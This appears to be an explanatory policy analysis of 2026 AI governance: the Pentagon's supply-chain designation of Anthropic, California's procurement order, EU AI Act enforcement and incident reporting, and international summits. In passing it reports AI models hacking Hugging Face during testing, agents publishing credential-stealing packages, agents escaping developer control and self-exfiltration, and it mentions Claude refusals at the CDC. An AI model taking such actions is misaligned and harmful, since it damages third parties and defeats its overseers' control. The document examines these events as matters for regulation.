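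Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the word covers skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

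#### Which ruling is more persuasive

The two readings of the statutes may be compatible. A company that openly restricts its product is hard to describe as an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, but it could be "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

Lin's account of the facts counters much of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to the disputed military operation.

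The majority's best point is about future models, since Anthropic trains values into each one and no buyer can fully inspect the result. But the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models that outsiders can't inspect.

Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. As the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

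The government argued that those channels would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that procurement regulations already appear to cover risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

The D.C. Circuit's interpretation could affect any developer that limits how customers use its models. Henderson warned that a contractor would count as a supply chain risk if it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says this creates uncertainty for companies that want defense work. A developer could keep its restrictions by staying out of the defense market, but the military would then buy from companies with fewer restrictions.

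#### Where the dispute stands

According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work. Lin's ruling rejected the wider measures, including the order to civilian agencies and the ban on unrelated business.

The boundary matters most to defense contractors. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon under the section 3252 designation, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. The department also said that contractors with a general license could use Claude even to write software for a national security system. Those assurances did not cover the separate exclusion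 under section 4713.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court does not appear to have answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

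The government has not acted as if it thinks Anthropic is a saboteur. By late April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using the company's Mythos model.

### California's response

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026, four days after Lin's injunction. The order calls procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". It does not name Anthropic, but one provision seems to be a direct response to the Pentagon.

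Under that provision, California's chief information security officer must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state purchasing officials must issue guidance so that departments can easily keep buying from the company. The officer may also review other federal procurement changes and recommend a response. The order does not define "improper". Because it covers "new" designations, it may not require a review of the one Anthropic received four weeks earlier.

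California can protect only its own purchases this way. A state finding in Anthropic's favor would not put Claude back on a Pentagon system or let a defense contractor use it there.

The order also asked officials to recommend conditions for the state's own vendors within 120 days, by 28 July:

- New certifications would have companies explain how they prevent the misuse of their technology. They would cover illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance.
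- Changes to contractor rules would keep the state from hiring companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

State agencies had the same 120 days to publish guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video, give employees access to approved AI tools, and produce a toolkit for collecting less personal data.

Of the two vendor conditions, a court judgment is the clearer test and would be easier for the state to apply. But it would miss many companies, because lawsuits often end in settlements without a finding of wrongdoing. The certifications could reach many more vendors, but each company would describe its own safeguards, and the order doesn't require anyone to test them. The listed subjects also leave out the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53, although officials could add them.

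The order has produced little that the public can see. California does not appear to have published the recommendations due in July, adopted a new certification or ruled on a federal designation. The main proposals in Newsom's November review do not rely on the state's purchasing power.

### The same tool with opposite aims

California wants to know how a vendor prevents unlawful surveillance, while the Pentagon wants the vendor to let the government decide what is lawful. A vendor could satisfy both by selling each a different version under different terms, so neither rule would necessarily change the model that everyone else uses.

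Rules on bias could conflict more directly. Under California's proposed certification, vendors would explain how they reduce harmful bias, while Trump's order treats some of these efforts as ideological. A developer might have to defend a training method to California as a safeguard against bias and also show the federal government that the same method is neutral.

Federal purchasing power has had much more effect so far than California's, because the Pentagon acted immediately and its decisions affect thousands of contractors. The Pentagon's action also led to two lawsuits within days. California asked for recommendations, which placed no new duties on companies and gave nobody much reason to sue.

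The next president can drop the "any lawful use" requirement and cancel the order on "woke AI", and Newsom's successor can withdraw N-5-26 just as easily. The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 could last longer. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it, a future administration could use it against a different developer for different reasons.

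## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act is harder to avoid than the conditions of a government contract, because a developer can turn down a contract and keep its other customers, but avoiding the Act would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a detailed way to comply.

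### Why advocates went to Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Safety groups therefore only had to get general-purpose models added to a bill already under consideration, rather than persuade anyone to start legislating. Most other governments were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations when the Act was proposed, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

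The other attraction was the reach of the EU's rules. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, European officials spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before reaching an agreement in June 2026. They needed the company's consent then, but since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model.

### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

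The Commission's original draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that ranked job applicants, for example, was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single intended use. The Future of Life Institute raised this problem before ChatGPT existed. Safety groups wanted the law to place duties on model developers, because a small company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect or repair that model.

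OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on what it called foundation models. More than 150 executives, from companies including Renault and Siemens, signed a letter warning that the text would hurt Europe's competitiveness.

The most serious opposition came from national governments, whose agreement the law needed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. France and Germany each had a company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the model rules. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser, had been France's digital minister.

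Negotiators settled the dispute that December. Parliament secured binding duties with fines, while the governments kept those duties broad and left the detail to a code that industry would help draft. CSIS reports that the negotiators never considered a shutdown requirement or duties on cloud providers, both of which were in California's SB 1047. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. European lawmakers would therefore accept less regulation of frontier models than Europe's reputation for strictness suggests.

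### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four additional duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
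- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

*Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

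The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, although Parliament or the member states can object. The rules have no revenue test, so a heavily funded company with few sales has the same duties as OpenAI. The European rules are better designed on coverage than any of the three US state laws.

### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others took part. According to the European Commission, the code has three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, Matthias Samwald the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on companies'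 internal governance.

The Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's broad duties into a procedure. A developer writes a safety framework and examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. SB 53 contains no such promise to hold back a model, though the strictness of the European promise depends on the criteria each company chooses. The public sees less than under SB 53, because the full framework goes to the AI Office and companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

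#### The outside-evaluation duty

The drafters' hardest argument was over whether to require outside evaluation. The Act lets companies evaluate their own models. Industry groups said that such a requirement would go beyond the law, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The final code requires independent evaluators unless a developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer can't find suitably qualified experts.

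The first exception is sensible if someone checks the comparison, since retesting every minor update would waste the time of scarce experts. The second is more worrying because few people are qualified, and a company has little reason to search hard for an evaluator it would rather not have. Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent exception, but its auditors check whether a company kept its promises rather than testing the model, as the European evaluators do.

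#### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It took a similar position in the United States, where it published a safety framework and sued over California's training-data law.

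A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet the four duties and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. Signing has a practical advantage, since the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will give them "increased trust".

### Enforcement since August 2026

The four duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It used that year for private "compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its first choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to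 comply.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with $68 billion a year in sales, the pace Anthropic reached in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The Commission quickly sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about the four duties.

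OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer questioning, because models that each company was testing had broken into other organizations' systems over the summer. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

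On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules.

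The AI Office's small staff may limit what it can do. Pisonero Hernández reported before its powers took effect that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. According to Fortune (2026), the EU has since begun to expand the office and plans to have more capacity for testing models by 2027. Until then, the Commission may struggle to independently verify what developers tell it.

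### Late standards and the simplification package

In EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the legal duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, a joint committee called JTC 21 writes them, building on international standards where those fit the Act's aims, according to Danish Standards' *AI Governance and Standards Summit* (2025).

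The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. Its standards mainly concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software, whose makers were due to comply from August 2026. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law's general requirements meant in practice.

The Commission proposed a simplification package in November 2025. Drafts had already circulated, and Euronews (2025) reported that Virkkunen would not say whether the changes would include a formal pause. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the delay in standards as one reason for amending the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

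| Part of the AI Act | What the package changed |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Delayed from August 2027 to August 2028 |
| AI that makes fake nude images or child sexual abuse material | Newly banned from December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
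| Documentation | Simpler for small and medium-sized companies |
| The four duties for models with systemic risk | Left in place |

The new dates come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The frontier rules probably survived partly because they didn't depend on the missing standards. The Act lets developers rely on the code until a harmonised standard for their duties exists, so companies could not complain of having no instructions. The broad wording that France and Germany wanted in 2023 may therefore have made the model rules more durable.

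The rules have not yet faced a serious test, and no company appears to have challenged them in court. Lawmakers have shown that they are willing to amend the Act within two years of its entry into force. The Commission can also weaken the rules by enforcing them leniently, without changing the text.

### Whether developers must report an incident during internal testing

OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' attack on Hugging Face. California says its own law, SB 53, did not require a report, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the company could plausibly have claimed it had no duty to report under the EU Act either. OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that the European rule works better.

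| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is hacking another company a "serious incident"? | No, unless it causes one of the harms listed in the Act | Yes, if the cybersecurity breach is serious |
| Does it count if the model is the attacker? | No, only attacks on the model count | Yes |
| Does the Act cover a model still in testing? | No, it must be on the EU market | Yes, at least if the developer plans to sell it there |

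#### What counts as serious

The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning finished products, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the models inside them. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

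The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, which suggests that a model can cause a breach as well as be its target. The code requires signatories to report, within five days, serious breaches to which their model contributed "directly or indirectly".

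These documents don't bind a court, but they matter because the Commission is the only enforcer of the model rules and OpenAI had signed the code. LawAI also makes a good argument from the purpose of incident reports, which is to tell regulators about dangers they can't see. A definition that excluded most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose.

#### Models that are not on the market

It is harder to say whether the Act covers internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI says it did not intend to release.

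Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the duty to report. It also thinks the report then had to cover the internal model, because omitting the main attacker would have made it almost useless. On this view, OpenAI had to report partly because it happened to release Sol during the incident. The case for a duty would have been much weaker if the internal model had acted alone.

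The Act can be read more broadly, because it requires developers to address risks that come from development, which would be difficult if their duties began only at release. Some legal scholars argue that the duties apply throughout development if a company intends to sell the model in the EU, although the Commission can't enforce them until release. But this argument doesn't cover models that a company plans to keep for its own use, which may be its most capable.

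In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and LawAI suggests that doubt about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

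Under the EU rules, a developer probably has to report a serious hack during testing if one of the models involved is on the EU market, but may not have to if all of them are internal. This is still better than SB 53's tests of deception and increased risk. But both laws are weakest on unreleased models, where a developer's newest capabilities first appear.

The expected investigations could settle part of this. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That approach would not depend on the faulty definition of a serious incident, but the Commission would still have to overcome the exemption for research, and lawyers were already questioning in October whether it could.

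LawAI proposes that the AI Office amend its guidelines, which it could do without new legislation, to confirm that attacks by a model count and to clarify when near misses do. A court would be less certain to uphold guidelines that covered purely internal models, so LawAI also suggests rewarding companies that report, much as aviation regulators protect people from punishment if they report safety problems.

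A clearer European duty to report incidents could also help American officials, because the Act lets EU regulators share some of what they learn with their US counterparts. US officials could then learn about incidents that no American law required an American company to report.

### The same people in several venues

The European and American texts have much in common, including safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. CSIS doubts that much of this is due to the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad because of the size of the EU market. It traces the first influential ideas to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, whose compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU negotiators then working on the rules for AI models.

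CSIS argues instead that the texts evolved together because many of the same people and groups worked on them. Besides Bengio, who supported SB 1047, it points to Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair of the code's transparency group and a co-author of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Many of the same civil society organizations, some funded by the same philanthropies, took part in both the EU and California. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied in both.

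The European Commission's published list of Scientific Panel members adds to this evidence. Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard helped lead the drafting of the code and now, as panel members, advise the officials who enforce the Act. Another member, Hjalmar Wijk, has worked at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

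Bengio pursued rules in Sacramento and Brussels at the same time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and the Commission announced the code's chairs the next day, after a selection process that had begun that summer. The dates therefore don't fit venue shopping, in which an advocate who loses in one place takes the cause to another. The Commission also chose Bengio, whereas advocates are usually described as choosing among institutions, because governments compete for the same experts when few people understand a subject.

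This makes agreement between the texts weaker evidence that their shared requirements are sound. If California and the EU had separately concluded that developers should publish safety frameworks, each conclusion would have supported the other, but if the same small group advised both, its mistakes could appear in both laws. CSIS notes that people from poorer countries were conspicuously absent from the process.

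CSIS's evidence shows who took part but not who wrote which clause, and companies' existing practices could have produced similar texts without any shared advisers. Laura Caroli, who worked on the CSIS report, had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, so she has direct knowledge of the talks but is also another example of the overlap.

The institutions shared advisers and heard the same ideas, but legislators, governors and national governments decided how much to adopt, so the results differ. California dropped outside audits against the advice of Bommasani's report, Illinois required them, and the European code kept outside evaluation with exceptions. The compute thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

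Companies still chose among venues deliberately. OpenAI accepted the European code after opposing SB 1047, while Meta rejected both.

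## AI summits and the United Nations

The EU can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't stop a company from building and using one elsewhere. Advocates who want limits on development itself have therefore gone to international summits and the United Nations. Since 2023, governments and companies have issued declarations and made promises at these forums, and the UN has set up a scientific panel, but no government has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI.

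### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that a strict law would drive developers elsewhere. Moving wouldn't free a company from rules that apply to models sold in a particular market, such as the EU's, but a developer could avoid a limit on training by training its model in a country without one and selling it in another.

A pause also fails if rivals don't join it. CAISI's July assessment put the leading Chinese open-weight model about six months behind. An American pause longer than that could end the country's lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down, perhaps because they had no new American models to learn from. Yoshua Bengio told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

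### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The United States and China both signed it, and Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* gives the total as 28 countries and the EU. Four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, however, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

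At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration that put innovation and inclusion alongside safety (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries, not including China, then aimed, according to the law firm Freshfields, to develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, but they missed that deadline.

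France called its February 2025 event the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

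India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration centered on access to AI and its economic benefits. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments, but these were to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Indian officials counted more than $200 billion in investment pledges.

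The later summits attracted more signatures partly because their declarations committed signatories to less. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about being left out. France and India also wanted investment, which made them unlikely to focus a summit on slowing the industry down.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The most consequential summit text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight promises. The companies said they would:

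- assess severe risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if safeguards could not reduce the risk enough;
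- keep improving their methods;
- assign staff and resources to keeping the promises;
- report publicly on their progress, and share sensitive details with governments;
- explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks.

The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can release a dangerous model without breaking its promise to withhold one, by setting the thresholds high or raising them later.

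### What the trackers found

Only four companies had published a safety framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12. Several companies published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably mattered.

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three are Chinese, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), which made the model that CAISI assessed in July. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

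Publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The nonprofit SaferAI did the most detailed scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

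Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that matched the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies' choices rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

The frameworks did badly on the central Seoul promise, to define how much risk each company would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

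These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a brief document scores badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings depend heavily on the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, while the tracker AI Lab Watch, which covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company replaced its policy in February 2026.

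Signatories have sometimes behaved worse than their documents would suggest. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its framework called for, then removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking. Four leading signatories have since weakened or dropped promises to pause, though one of them, Anthropic, withheld Mythos from the public.

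### How the promises became duties

Parts of the Seoul text reappeared in later rules, some of them almost unchanged.

| Seoul promise | What later rules require |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish one |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | SB 53 requires developers to describe how they set thresholds; the EU code requires criteria for acceptable risk |
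| Give public reasons for any change of approach | SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons |
| Explain the part outsiders play | SB 53 requires developers to disclose it; Illinois also requires a yearly audit |
| Withhold a model if the risk stays too high | No equivalent in the three state laws; signatories of the EU code promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |

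Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the Seoul summit spread the practice. This made SB 53 easier for companies to accept, but it may also have limited the law, because legislators adopted the companies' promises about documentation and left out the promise that could stop a release.

Making a promise legally binding does not make it measurable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that reviewers who grade commitments as written will have to interpret them, a problem Illinois auditors will face from 2028. The paper also describes an alternative in which the company first converts each commitment into specific controls, as financial firms do.

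### Red lines and the UN's new bodies

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and senior AI company staff, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do, what nobody may use AI for, and how to enforce these limits. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Unlike the Seoul thresholds, such limits would apply equally to every company. As of December 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed on any.

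In August 2025 the UN General Assembly chose a slower approach, creating a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes evidence without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

The first dialogue took place in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Poorer countries had almost no part in writing the American and European rules, so the dialogue changes which countries are heard.

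After AI agents escaped their developers' control that summer, safety returned to the top of the agenda. Twenty-two leaders and ministers issued a statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. None of the 22 came from the United States or China.

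Two days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions.

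### The Paris Call

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November 2026, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it that day, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone soon joined them. By 23 November, Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government.

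The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would have required a similar shutdown capability.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with their existing practices, so a company that allows little testing now can continue to allow little. Five of the first six countries had backed September's call for mandatory testing, but companies probably would not have signed without the softer wording.

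The Paris Call defines incidents better than SB 53 does but creates no duty to report them. It refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and to early signs of serious harm, which would cover the Hugging Face attack without proof of deception or injury. Its signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken it. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. That would give the text legal force, but commitments qualified by "where appropriate" would still be easy to satisfy.

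### Guterres's request and the absent powers

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants it to include independent oversight, shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that lack expertise. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

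A year is short by UN standards. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade, and Guterres was still urging them the next day to start negotiating a binding agreement, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, backed buying AI only on terms that let the buyer cut off the model in an emergency, which a small state could attempt without a treaty.

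The main obstacle is that the two countries with the most advanced developers have not joined. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November meeting in Paris, but the United States did not sign.

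China objects more to rules that a rival bloc might control than to international governance itself. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques and "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting such models would complicate any agreement on shutdowns, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call either. Meta's leadership wants to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Google's absence is harder to explain, since Demis Hassabis had responded favorably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown.

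### Whether texts that bind no one matter

The Seoul summit's voluntary texts are good evidence that such texts can supply wording for later laws. But California or the EU could have enacted alone every provision that became law. Advocates went to international forums for limits that several states would have to observe jointly, and the forums have produced no binding rule of that kind. Such a limit would require the participation of the United States and China, a way for each to verify the other's compliance, and agreed thresholds, which ministers have been promising since 2024.

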